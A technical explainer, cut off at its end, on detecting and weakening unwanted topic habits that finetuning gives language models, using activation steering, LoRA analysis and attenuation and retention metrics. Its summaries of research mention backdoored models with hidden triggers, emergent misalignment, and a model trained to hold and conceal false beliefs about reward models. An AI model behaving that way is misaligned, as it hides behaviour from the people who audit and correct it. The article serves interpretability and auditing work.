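# Steering concept-specific behaviours learned during finetuning

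## The problem and how success is measured

Finetuning trains an existing language model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Developers use it to give a general model a house style, knowledge of a product or skill at a task. It can also teach the model unintended habits, such as raising one topic in unrelated answers. Researchers who work on steering these concept-specific behaviours study whether such a habit corresponds to a direction in the model's internal activations or in its weights, and whether developers can weaken that direction without changing the rest of the finetuning.

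OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models, from GPT-5.1 onwards, increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the GPT-5.1 launch. OpenAI traced the habit to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards some outputs over others, for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward for that personality was higher for answers with creature words than for answers to the same problem without them. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions. The habit also spread beyond that personality during training, as mentions rose by nearly the same relative proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt as in samples with it.

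Finetuning examples that teach a model wanted traits often teach it unwanted ones too. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) rewrote all the answers to a set of short maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters, then finetuned GPT-4.1 on them. The model showed both traits on unrelated chat prompts. Tan and colleagues call learning one trait without the other "selective learning". Their remedy changes the training data, so it must be applied before finetuning.

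For example, a company might finetune a general assistant on its own documents and support transcripts. Afterwards the assistant writes in the company's formal style and correctly answers questions about the company's new products, but it also mentions submarines when a user asks for a pasta recipe or help with a spreadsheet. The submarine habit is the target behaviour, which the company now wants to weaken. The company wants to keep the formal style and the product knowledge that the assistant also learned from finetuning.

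Going back to the base model, the assistant as it was before this finetuning, would remove the submarines, but also the style and the product facts. Repeating the finetuning on cleaner data is better if there is time, but someone first has to find out which data caused the problem. OpenAI found the cause, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of later training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so the company had to rely on a written instruction in Codex, its coding tool.

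### What finetuning changes

A language model is a function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for each possible next token. In ordinary training, an algorithm shifts every weight slightly to make the token that actually comes next in an example more probable. Finetuning continues from the base model's weights, using new examples or, in reinforcement learning, rewards.

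Finetuning changes the model's weights from W₀ to W₁, and the difference, ΔW = W₁ − W₀, contains everything the finetuning did. In the running example, ΔW holds the style, the product facts and the submarines in one set of unlabelled numbers. Nothing in ordinary training keeps the three apart, since a formal paragraph about a product that also mentions a submarine updates the same weights for all three at once.

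Many developers finetune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues published in 2022. LoRA freezes the original weights and adds a restricted update ΔW = BA, where B and A are thin matrices learned during finetuning. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns. With r = 16, LoRA learns 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the full matrix's roughly 16.8 million entries.

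The number r is the rank of the change. With r = 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, so for an input vector x, the finetuned matrix produces the original matrix's output plus (a·x)b. The vector a determines which inputs trigger the change and how strongly, and b is the vector that is scaled and added to the output. A LoRA of rank 16 is a sum of sixteen such changes.

### Directions in activations and in weights

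Most language models are transformers, which process text through a sequence of layers. At every token position, a transformer holds a vector called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from this vector and the vectors at earlier positions, then adds the update to the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into next-token probabilities. The numbers in the vector are called activations, and they differ for every text. The older GPT-2-XL has 1,600 activations per position, and current models with 7 or 8 billion weights have around 4,000.

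A direction in activation space is a vector v whose length doesn't matter, so we set it to 1 for convenience. The dot product v·h measures how far the current activation h points along v. Adding αv to h moves the activation by α along v, or backwards if α is negative.

In an early experiment that is almost the reverse of the running example, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) made GPT-2-XL bring up weddings whatever the prompt was about. As *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* describes, they subtracted the activations for one short prompt from those for another and added the resulting "weddings" vector to the residual stream. At the best layer, more than 90% of completions contained wedding-related words, against about 2% without the vector. A single direction can therefore be enough to make a model raise one topic whatever the prompt is about. The experiment doesn't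 show that finetuning creates a habit in the same form, or that subtracting a vector undoes one cleanly.

Such experiments are based on the linear representation hypothesis, the hypothesis that networks represent concepts as directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a concept as linearly represented if its presence corresponds to one fixed direction and a dot product with that direction can detect it. The direction can lie at any angle and need not line up with any single number in the residual stream, so researchers need special methods to find it.

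*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature a network uses is a linear direction, from a weak version, in which some features are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for example, and the numbers they use in addition on a spiral. The weak version has a lot of support, including for sentiment, political perspective and refusal, but a result for one concept in one layer of one model does not establish the same for other concepts, layers or models. Results also depend on how a feature is described. In a network that had learned to play the board game Othello, linear detectors for "black" and "white" stones reached only 62–75% accuracy, while detectors for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%. The survey also reports linear representations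 for relations that co-occur often in text, such as country and capital, but none for rare ones, such as company and chief executive. By analogy, a submarine habit repeated many times in the training data may be a better candidate for a direction than a product fact stated twice, but this is a guess.

Directions exist in weight space too. A model with 7 billion weights is a point in a space of 7 billion dimensions, one for each weight, and ΔW is the vector from the base model to the finetuned one. Developers can scale that vector, subtract part of it or add a vector from another training run. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) credits Ilharco and colleagues with vectors of this kind, which change a model's behaviour when they are added to or removed from its weights.

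The two kinds of direction are related but not interchangeable. Standard activation steering adds the same vector for every text, while the effect of a weight change depends on the input, as the rank-one formula (a·x)b shows. If a·x is about the same for every text, the weight change adds a nearly constant multiple of b, and subtracting that multiple from the activations could nearly cancel it. If a·x is large for some texts and close to zero for others, a constant subtraction will be too weak for the former or too strong for the latter.

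Researchers use three main types of intervention. Activation steering adds, subtracts or projects out a vector in the residual stream while the model runs. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and crosscoders express activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, so researchers can turn down the dictionary entries, or latents, associated with the behaviour. Weight-space edits subtract a scaled direction from the weights, which changes the model permanently.

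### Expression rate, attenuation and retention

The expression rate of a behaviour is the fraction of a model's answers that show it, measured over a fixed set of prompts. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measure this rate on test models, which researchers finetune to have a known behaviour so that they can check methods against it. They sample one answer to each of 435 prompts and have another language model judge whether the behaviour appears. In their validation, the judge's accuracy ranged from 88.6% for a preference for Italian food, where it is hard to decide what counts, to 99.2% for false facts about baking cakes.

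Suppose that the company's assistant mentions submarines in 2% of its answers to everyday questions before finetuning, in 80% after finetuning and in 10% once an intervention is running. Attenuation is the share of the finetuning-induced rise that the intervention removes:

attenuation = 1 − (steered − base) / (finetuned − base)

That gives 1 − (10 − 2) / (80 − 2) = 1 − 8/78, or about 90%.

Retention applies to the changes that the company wants to keep, and it is the share of a finetuning-induced change that survives the intervention:

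retention = (steered − base) / (finetuned − base)

If 30% of the base model's answers are in formal style, 90% of the finetuned model's and 84% of the steered model's, retention of the style is (84 − 30) / (90 − 30) = 54/60 = 90%. If finetuning raises accuracy on product questions from 10% to 85% and steering lowers it to 70%, retention of the product facts is (70 − 10) / (85 − 10) = 60/75 = 80%. The two figures should be reported separately, because an average would hide that the model retained less of the facts than of the style.

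Both formulas subtract the base rate because a base model rarely has a rate of zero. The submarine habit has a real counterpart in Szablewski and colleagues' set of small models that bring up submarines in conversations on military subjects. The base version of one of them, OLMo2-1B, already did so on 20.7% of military prompts, and one training recipe raised the rate to 80.5%. An intervention that brought the rate back to 20.7% would completely undo the finetuning, for an attenuation of 100%. Lowering the rate to zero would give 135%, but that would be no improvement, because the model would avoid submarines where its base version reasonably mentioned them.

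Attenuation is a ratio, so it is unreliable when finetuning raised the behaviour only a little. The submarine recipe raised the behaviour by 59.8 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.7 points if the two measurements are treated as independent. The same recipe raised the Italian food preference from 3.0% to 11.5%, a rise of 8.5 points with a standard error of about 1.7. For food, the denominator alone has a standard error of about a fifth of its value, so a difference between 70% and 85% attenuation could easily be noise.

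Retention covers only what finetuning changed. An intervention can also damage abilities the model had all along, such as arithmetic, and the natural baseline for measuring this is the finetuned model before the intervention. Any such change is an off-target effect, as is any loss of retention. These effects are common. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered around 50 behaviours in each of three models and scored the outputs on 67. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs they tested showed a statistically significant effect of one behaviour on another. Much of the variation followed a single pattern, from long, elaborate answers to terse ones. This matters for the company in the example because steering another behaviour could easily change a trait like formal style.

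### Which prompts to test on

The test prompts have to include questions where mentioning the topic is correct, as well as everyday questions where it is not. A model that can no longer talk about submarines at all will never mention one in a pasta recipe, so its attenuation on everyday questions will be close to perfect, but it will fail a user who asks how a submarine dives. Suppose 98% of the finetuned model's answers to questions about submarines discuss them. If 97% still do after the intervention, it has weakened the habit of bringing up submarines elsewhere without harming the model's ability to discuss them when asked. If only 40% do, the intervention has reduced the unwanted mentions but also caused the model to leave out submarines where they are relevant.

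OpenAI encountered the same distinction with its creatures. When it searched GPT-5.5's finetuning data for overused words, it found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the habit, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The Codex instruction, as quoted by Willison (2026), forbids talking about such creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". An intervention on activations or weights has no such exception unless someone builds one in, and only prompts on the topic can show whether the model still mentions the creatures when they are relevant.

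The same reasoning applies to everything else on the list of things to keep. Ong and colleagues point out that a side effect shows up only where the affected behaviour could appear, and they test on six kinds of prompt, from coding problems to angry customer messages. The company can't use recipe questions to check whether the model still states its product facts correctly.

The choice of prompts also depends on whether the habit appears everywhere or only after a trigger. The assistant in the running example mentions submarines whatever the user asks. Szablewski and colleagues build habits that need a trigger. They describe a habit as a trigger, the context that brings it out, plus a reaction, what the model then does. Their OLMo2-1B model with the 80.5% rate on military prompts mentioned submarines in none of its answers to 1,000 general prompts. A trigger can be as narrow as one special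 token. Tan and colleagues finetuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code whose prompts contained such a token and 6,000 examples of secure code whose prompts did not. The resulting model gave misaligned answers when the token was present and ordinary ones otherwise.

When a habit has a trigger, a single overall rate can hide it. If 1% of a company's traffic is about military matters and the habit appears in 80% of that traffic, it adds only 0.8 percentage points to the overall rate. Researchers therefore need to measure the expression rate separately on trigger prompts and general prompts. The trigger also matters for the intervention, because a constant subtraction keeps acting on the other 99% of conversations, where it may do damage and has no habit to remove. The goblin habit was only partly tied to a trigger. OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, and most of the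 mentions stayed there, but the habit spread well beyond it.

### Why one strength setting is not enough

Most interventions have an adjustable strength. In activation steering, it is α, the length of the subtracted vector, and a weight edit has a similar multiplier. The table continues the invented example and shows what changing the strength might do.

| Strength | Submarine rate | Attenuation | Formal-style rate | Retention |
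|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0% | 90% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 50% | 87% | 95% |
| 1.0 | 10% | 90% | 84% | 90% |
| 1.5 | 2% | 100% | 66% | 60% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 103% | 45% | 25% |

The same steering direction would look selective if tested only at strength 1.0 and destructive if tested only at 2.0. A fair evaluation therefore needs the whole curve of off-target effects against attenuation. Two methods can then be compared by their off-target effects at the same attenuation, say 90%. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also calls for measuring the target behaviour's response over a range of strengths, the effect on behaviours that should not change, and the loss of general capability. *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) found severe degradation from one steering tool at one strength, and lists the single setting among its limitations.

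Where researchers have measured curves, the slope usually goes the wrong way. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models and found that, for methods with a dial, side effects generally grew along with the intended effect. No activation steering method achieved a stronger effect than a well-written prompt without also doing more damage. Their task was to make models express a concept, so the result does not settle how well steering removes a habit that finetuning put there. It is still a good reason to put a plain written instruction, like OpenAI's, on the same plot. (Yang and colleagues also report a "retention" score, but theirs is the share of the steering effect that survives in other languages.)

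A setting chosen from the curve can look safe by luck. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered seven behaviours up and down in four models, 56 combinations in all. For each combination, he tried a range of strengths and kept the most effective setting whose estimated loss on three standard benchmarks stayed within a budget, after allowing for sampling error. He then tested that setting unchanged on fresh questions. With a budget of one percentage point, 32 of the 56 combinations had no usable strength above zero, and only 9 of the other 24 passed on the fresh questions for both behaviour and capability. With a budget of three points, 40 of 55 passed. Raj acknowledges that some of the failures under the one-point budget may come from cautious error bars rather than real damage.

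Passing also did not rule out other off-target effects, because a curve shows only the effects chosen for its axis. At the three-point settings, accuracy fell by an average of 10.24 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems not used in the selection. However, the GSM8K test had only 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 conditions.

### Why the control is a random direction

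A large enough push on the activations in any direction will eventually wreck the text, and the expression rate will fall because the model no longer writes coherently about anything, including submarines. To claim that a particular direction encodes the behaviour, researchers have to show that a push of the same size in an arbitrary direction lowers the rate much less. If subtracting the submarine direction takes the rate from 80% to 10%, and subtracting a random vector of equal length takes it from 80% to 75%, then size alone accounts for an attenuation of about 6% and the choice of direction accounts for the rest.

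Random vectors suit this purpose because in a space with thousands of dimensions they are almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to any direction of interest. The cosine between two directions is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. For random directions in d dimensions, it varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√d. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) measured a standard deviation of 0.014 in Qwen3-14B, which matches the formula's prediction for its 5,120-dimensional residual stream. A random vector of the same length as the learned one therefore has almost none of its content. A single random vector could still have an unusual effect by chance, so Raj used 20 for each of his 109 settings. The learned directions raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, compared with 0.001 for random directions of equal length. Ong and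 colleagues found that random directions changed their judge's scores by about 0.007 on a four-point scale, compared with 0.20 to 0.25 for a typical significant side effect. For a weight edit, the matching control is a random weight change of the same overall size and, if the edit has low rank, of the same rank.

Two vectors of the same length can change a model's output by very different amounts, because the model is more sensitive to some directions than to others. Luo and colleagues therefore adjust the length of each random vector until it shifts the model's predictions on neutral prompts as much as the real vector does. Raj ran a similar control, and his learned directions still had far stronger effects than the random ones.

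A direction can beat a random one without being specific to the concept. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compares vectors for simple word tasks with vectors of equal length from other sources. In a Llama model, the right vector had an effect of 0.824, and none of the four alternatives exceeded 0.085. In a Qwen model, the right vector scored 0.544, above a random one at 0.175 but below three vectors with related structure, which scored between 0.612 and 0.665. The company in the example would do well to test an "aircraft" direction of equal length as well as the random one. If subtracting the aircraft direction also makes the submarines disappear, the company has found a direction for vehicles, or for changing the subject, and subtracting it may also remove product facts.

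## What finetuning changes inside the model

Whether one direction can remove the submarine habit depends on how finetuning produced the habit. Subtracting a fixed vector works well if finetuning shifts the model's activations in nearly the same way for every text, but not if the shift varies with the text (see the previous section).

### Splitting the change into a constant and a varying part

Take one weight matrix, and let z be the vector that it multiplies at some position in a text. Finetuning adds ΔWz to the matrix's output. If μ is the average of z over many texts, the addition splits into two terms:

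ΔWz = ΔWμ + ΔW(z − μ)

The term ΔWμ is the same vector for every text, while ΔW(z − μ) varies with the text and averages to zero. The mean squared lengths of the two terms therefore add up to the mean squared length of the whole change, so researchers can calculate what share of the change is constant. This share can mislead slightly because it refers to squared lengths. If the constant term has 89% of the total, the varying term still has about a third of the typical length of the whole change, since √0.11 ≈ 0.33.

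In the running example, the company also trained the assistant to write formally in every answer. The push towards formal style should be about as constant as the push towards submarines, so the constant term, ΔWμ, would probably be the sum of both. Although a constant habit is easy to cancel, it is therefore hard to distinguish from other constant changes.

### A trace of the training topic in unrelated text

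If finetuning adds a constant shift to the model's activations, the shift should be visible even on text unrelated to the training data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran a base model and its finetuned version on the same 10,000 samples of ordinary text, took the difference between their middle-layer activations, and averaged it separately at each of the first five token positions. Changes specific to one text mostly cancel out in the averages, leaving the changes that finetuning makes regardless of the text.

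The researchers read these vectors with Patchscope, a method that inserts a vector into a neutral prompt and records which tokens the model then predicts. They also steered the finetuned model by adding each vector to its activations while it answered 20 unrelated chat prompts, scaling the vector up as much as they could while the text stayed coherent. One test model had learned a preference for cats from training only on number sequences. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered version of this model wrote about "cozy cat coffee".

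The study covered 33 test models built on seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned to give harmful advice, six had learned to play a game around a secret word, and one was the cat model. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the training topic, depending on the test model. Minder and colleagues also gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5 and had it work out what each model had learned. This agent could ask each model five questions, and it identified the general topic or behaviour for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that could ask 50 questions but saw no activations. It was less accurate on details, scoring at least 4 out of 5 for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the other agent.

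These results show that adding the vector can reveal the finetuning topic, but subtracting it may not remove the learned behaviour. One experiment in the study comes closer to testing removal. The researchers ran the base and finetuned models side by side and, at every position, replaced the finetuned activation's component along the average difference between the models' activations with the base model's component, leaving the rest unchanged. If that direction matters to what the model learned, the replacement should make the finetuned model worse at predicting its finetuning documents.

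It did so in all three models tested, and by much more than the same replacement along control directions. In a Qwen and a Llama model, it also slightly improved predictions on unrelated text, which suggests that the constant push was partly overfitting. Every finetuning document was about the same subject, so a constant push toward that subject could lower the training loss. In the Gemma model, predictions on unrelated text got slightly worse, but by about as much as with the control directions. The experiment measured only prediction loss, not how often the model would still state its false facts.

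### One fixed vector can reproduce a finetuned behaviour

A trace could also be a by-product of training that plays little part in the behaviour. To rule this out, researchers can check whether the vector alone produces the behaviour in the base model. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) did this with Gemma 3 12B in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. They studied how a model learns something general from scattered examples. For instance, a model finetuned to pick the risky option in many scenarios may afterwards describe itself as risk-seeking.

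Wang and colleagues trained a LoRA on a single layer and recorded the vector it added at 20 positions in a training example and 20 in a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The absolute cosines between these 40 vectors were almost always close to 1, so the LoRA was pushing along a single line whatever the text was about. Absolute values don't show whether two vectors point in the same direction or in opposite directions. Cosines also don't measure length, so the LoRA could still have added more of the vector at some positions than at others.

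The researchers then extracted one fixed vector from the LoRA and added it to the base model. On a task where the model had to learn an unnamed numerical function, the extracted vectors matched the LoRA in early layers, though they varied more and generalised less well. Vectors that the researchers trained directly, without a LoRA, did at least as well as the LoRA on every task except the backdoor described below. For the function task and a task about disguised city names, the researchers added these vectors only at the code name's tokens, so the method itself depended partly on the input.

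The backdoor is the most surprising case because the model had to choose risky options when a trigger was in the prompt and safe ones otherwise, which seems to require a change that depends on the input. Yet one vector, always added at the last token before the answer, reached nearly 100% accuracy on new examples of the same kind. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vector changes what the last token attends to, so that the model's existing attention mechanism picks up information from the trigger when it is present. In support of this, the trigger stopped working when they restored the base model's attention queries at the last token in all layers, though they call the evidence preliminary. Neither the vector nor the LoRA got the model to report that it had a backdoor, which was the original aim of the task.

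A habit that appears only with a trigger does not always come from a change that depends on the trigger. A model that mentions submarines only in military conversations might have received a constant push that affects what it says only when the conversation is already about the military. Subtracting a constant could then cancel the push exactly, even though the habit appears only in some conversations.

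The experiments also show that there may be no unique vector. When Wang and colleagues trained vectors for the same function from different random starting points, the vectors had low cosine similarity with each other. They also had little in common with the obvious candidate, the activations for the function's real name minus those for its code name. Several quite different directions can therefore produce the same behaviour, and the one a researcher finds may not be the one finetuning used.

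### Keeping and removing the shared part

Reproducing a behaviour with a vector shows that the vector is sufficient for it. Removing the vector eliminates the behaviour only if the vector is also necessary. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) tested both in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*. They trained rank-8 LoRAs on 18 language models and split what each LoRA added into ΔWμ, which they call the shared component, and the remainder, ΔW(z − μ). Then they ran each model with only the shared component and again with only the remainder.

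The 26 benchmarks include 17 tasks, such as answering science questions and classifying news articles. Four are traits, which are answering in French, as a pirate, as a grumpy critic or in bullet points. Three are transformations that the model can already perform, such as repeating its input. The last two are maps, arbitrary codes that a model can learn only from the finetuning data, such as a table that assigns a word to each letter. The table below gives the share of the LoRA's gain over the base model that remained in each case. The last column converts the result of removing the shared component into attenuation, treating each gain as if it were a target behaviour.

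| Benchmarks | Gain with only the shared component | Gain with the shared component removed | Attenuation from removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 tasks | 85% | 61% | 39% |
| 4 traits | 88% | 33% | 67% |
| 3 transformations | 92% | 57% | 43% |
| 2 maps | 74% | 26% | 74% |

On the tasks, the shared component alone gives 85% of the gain, and the remainder alone gives 61%. These add up to 146%, so the two parts overlap in what they can do. Removing the shared component therefore loses only 39% of the gain.

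Even 39% may overstate the attenuation for the tasks. Gröger and colleagues estimated the shared component at the last token of the prompt and subtracted it at every position, including positions where it may not have been the right vector. When they estimated a separate vector for the earlier positions and subtracted each vector only at the positions it was estimated for, 84% of the gain survived, an attenuation of 16%. When they instead projected the shared direction out of everything the LoRA added, 75% survived, an attenuation of 25%.

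The traits are closer to a submarine habit than the tasks are, because the model has to do the same thing in every answer, and the results for them are more encouraging. For French, the result was even clearer with a language identifier than with the main score, which compares wording. The shared component alone kept 99% of the gain, and removing it left 16%. But this test was more favourable than removing a single direction would be, because Gröger and colleagues knew exactly what the LoRA had added and removed a separate vector at every weight matrix it had changed, in every layer. Each LoRA had learned only one behaviour, so the experiment didn't test whether other finetuned behaviours would survive the removal.

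The evidence for a constant shift comes more from these interventions than from measurements of how constant the change looks. The shared component held 89% of the squared length of what the LoRAs added, on tasks and behaviours alike, but even an untrained LoRA makes fairly constant changes. When Gröger and colleagues gave a LoRA random weights, the changes it made to the model's hidden states on the tasks had an average cosine of 0.84 with their own mean, compared with 0.91 for trained LoRAs. This may be because almost any ΔW will produce a large ΔWμ if the inputs z have a large average μ. The same caution applies to the cosines that Wang and colleagues measured. However, the shift from a random LoRA does not point in the right direction. Gröger and colleagues also trained a "shift adapter", which learns only one constant vector per layer, and it matched the LoRAs' accuracy on the tasks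 (74.6% against 74.5%, from a base of 62.0%). Its vectors had an average cosine of 0.64 with the shared components of the trained LoRAs, but 0.06 with those of the random ones.

Subtracting such a vector only from the first word of the answer onward may be too late. With the LoRA switched on only while the model read the prompt, 83% of the gain remained, compared with 12% when it was on only while the model wrote the answer. A few behaviours in models without instruction tuning showed the opposite pattern. The size of the subtraction also matters. When Gröger and colleagues shortened a trained shift to 80% of its length, at least 90% of the gain survived, and at 61% about half did. Cancelling a fifth of the shift would thus do very little, and the behaviour would fall steeply only after that.

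### Directions that exist before finetuning

A short vector can't hold much new knowledge, so if a constant shift by one vector is enough to produce a behaviour, the base model must supply the rest. Gröger and colleagues tested this on OLMo-2-7B, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its original training. After 9 billion tokens of training, a LoRA could teach the model to answer in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin scripts, but a constant shift could teach it only 7 or 8. After 105 billion tokens, the two methods did about equally well. The constant shift worked well only after the model had learned the scripts from its general training data.

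More direct evidence comes from emergent misalignment, in which a model finetuned on something narrow, such as bad medical advice, starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for the responsible directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any such finetuning. The model read the same answer after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other describing the same speaker as carefully cautious. Because only the system prompt changed, the difference in activations reflected who the model had been told was speaking. From many such differences, Nadaf calculated a small set of directions, called a subspace, for each of four fields, including code and sports. The four subspaces overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would.

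Nadaf then added this shared "persona" subspace to the activations of the original model. As he increased the strength of the addition, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 45.4%, while a random vector of equal length had no effect. A model he had finetuned on bad advice gave misaligned answers to the same questions 27.7% of the time. Separately, in three published test models, each finetuned on a different kind of bad advice, training had moved the activations in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters. Finetuning had apparently strengthened the model's existing representation of a reckless speaker.

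Removing misalignment again worked much less completely than producing it. When Nadaf projected the subspace out of the finetuned model's activations while it answered, misalignment fell by 36% (confidence interval 17% to 52%). He can't tell whether the remaining misalignment came through other routes or the operation was too weak. Projecting the subspace out throughout finetuning prevented misalignment entirely, but the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour it was being finetuned on. The activation directions also did not translate simply into weights. When he subtracted the persona component from the weight changes of the three published models, misalignment did not fall, though that component made up only 0.3% of the total weight change.

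These results come from one model that its developers had already trained to follow instructions, so they do not show when the persona directions first appeared. Recklessness is also a broader trait than a habit about one concept, such as submarines. Finetuning could plausibly produce a submarine habit by strengthening an existing submarine direction, since any capable base model already represents the concept. If so, removing the direction entirely could also damage the model's answers to questions about submarines. It would be safer to return activity along the direction to its level in the base model, as Minder and colleagues did in their replacement experiment.

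### Does narrow training make the traces too clear?

Most of this evidence comes from models finetuned on only one thing. A company's training data is more varied, and Minder and colleagues suspected that the traces they found were clearer than those a realistic training run would leave. They kept 40,000 documents containing false facts and mixed in increasing amounts of ordinary web text. Even one ordinary text for every ten documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of both, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2 on any model, and with twice as much ordinary text, steering with the difference gave results close to those without it.

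The models usually still learned the false facts, so the behaviour could remain even when most of its trace was gone. One small Llama model was a partial exception because it also learned the facts less well. Minder and colleagues found almost no traces after the broad finetuning that turns a base model into a chat assistant, and partial traces after finetuning on a wider field. The company's assistant, which learned a style, product facts and submarines from one dataset, probably falls somewhere in between.

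How researchers build a test model also matters in other ways. Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods to give 61 test models the cake, Italian food and submarine habits from the previous section. The most realistic method repeated a stage of OLMo's original training that teaches a model to prefer one answer over another, with examples of the habit making up less than 2.5% of the data. The other six methods trained a finished model further on preference pairs, example conversations or synthetic documents, either alone or mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data.

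The researchers adjusted the amount of training until models with the same habit expressed it at similar rates. Otherwise, a trace might be clearer in one model simply because its habit was stronger. The five OLMo submarine models in the main comparison mentioned submarines in 74.9% to 80.5% of answers on military subjects and in at most 0.4% of answers to general prompts. The researchers left out the submarine models trained on documents because another language model could often guess their habit from ordinary answers alone.

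Models that expressed a habit at nearly equal rates still had very different traces of it. The researchers converted each model's average activation difference in the last layer directly into token probabilities and added up the share that went to tokens related to the habit. This share was 69% for the submarine model trained on example conversations alone and 3.4% for the one trained by the realistic method, although the second model's habit was if anything slightly stronger. The clarity of a trace is therefore not a measure of the habit's strength.

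The researchers also repeated the steering test from Minder and colleagues. They added the average difference to the activations and asked a language model that did not know the habit to guess it from the answers. The realistic method gave the lowest or second-lowest score for every habit. Steering revealed the food preference best from the middle layer and the submarine fixation best from later ones. They also trained new submarine models on wholly synthetic examples. The fixation was harder to detect in these than in the originals, although both expressed it at similar rates.

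Sparse autoencoders did worse. The researchers used an existing autoencoder with 16,384 latents for one layer of a small Gemma model and checked whether the latents strengthened by finetuning had labels related to the habit. On general prompts, only one of 12 test models scored above the level expected from noise, and only slightly (0.062 against 0.057). On military prompts, all five Gemma submarine models scored above the noise level. The autoencoder thus detected the habit mainly when the conversation was already on the trigger subject, so an auditor would have to know which subject to test. The researchers note that this result covers only one autoencoder and models with a billion weights.

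The two studies disagree about data mixing. Szablewski and colleagues used activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words, to compare OLMo models trained with and without unrelated data. Mixing clearly lowered the oracles' accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. The studies may disagree partly because Szablewski and colleagues trained the mixed models until the expression rates matched, whereas Minder and colleagues kept the number of false-fact documents fixed.

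Szablewski and colleagues found a more consistent effect when they trained fresh models on the answers of existing test models. The fresh models picked up the habits at similar rates, but the oracles identified those habits only 16.3% of the time, compared with 41.1% for the originals. The researchers suggest that the originals may be easy to read partly because their training texts had an unnatural style, which the fresh models never saw. If so, part of the constant shift in many test models comes from the style of the training texts, and subtracting the shift might remove traces of that style while leaving much of the habit in place. The researchers did not test this, since they added the vectors to reveal habits but did not subtract them to suppress any.

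### Two topics in one finetuned model

The company's problem involves several changes at once, and averaging the activations mixes them together. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the changes using the model's outputs. At each position in a set of ordinary texts, they subtracted the base model's logits (the scores it converts into next-token probabilities) from the finetuned model's. The result shows which tokens finetuning made more likely at that point, even if the model would never have chosen them.

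The researchers put the largest increases into a table with one row for each position and one column for each token. They then used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates the table as a product of two smaller ones, M ≈ WH. Each row of H is a group of tokens that tend to rise together, and W records how strongly each group is present at each position. They chose the number of groups in advance.

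The method was tested on a model finetuned on false facts about both cake baking and comments in Python code. Of the five groups, one contained words such as "cake", "culinary" and "bakery" in English and Chinese. Another contained "script", "code" and "source", but also "Cake". The method therefore separated the two topics fairly well. It also isolated a feature of the training texts themselves, since a further group consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters from the headings of the synthetic documents.

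Separating the topics depends on the part of the change that varies between contexts. If finetuning raised the cake tokens and the code tokens by the same amounts at every position, every row of the table would be identical, and no factorisation could reveal that there were two topics. Kocher and colleagues explicitly assume that different changes show up to different degrees in different contexts. A habit, by contrast, is easy to subtract when the change is the same across contexts. For the company, the most useful texts would bring out the submarines and the formal style to different degrees.

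The method also works better on mixed training data than the activation differences do. Kocher and colleagues compared a simpler version, which only counts how often each token is among the largest increases, with the method of Minder and colleagues on models trained with up to twice as much ordinary text as false-fact documents. The simpler version found more relevant tokens at every ratio. They also applied it to a 70-billion-weight Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer, and then to hide them. One pass found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. One such token was "chocolate", which matches a belief that recipes score better with chocolate in them, even where it does not belong.

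A list of tokens can show the company that its assistant has learned something about submarines, but to intervene, the company still has to find a vector it can subtract from the activations or weights. That vector must produce the rise in those tokens without changing the formal style.

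## Subtracting a direction from the activations

To use activation steering against the submarine habit, the company first needs a vector for the habit. It then must choose a layer, a strength and a rule for editing the activation at each token. All these choices affect how much of the formal style and product knowledge remains.

### Finding the direction

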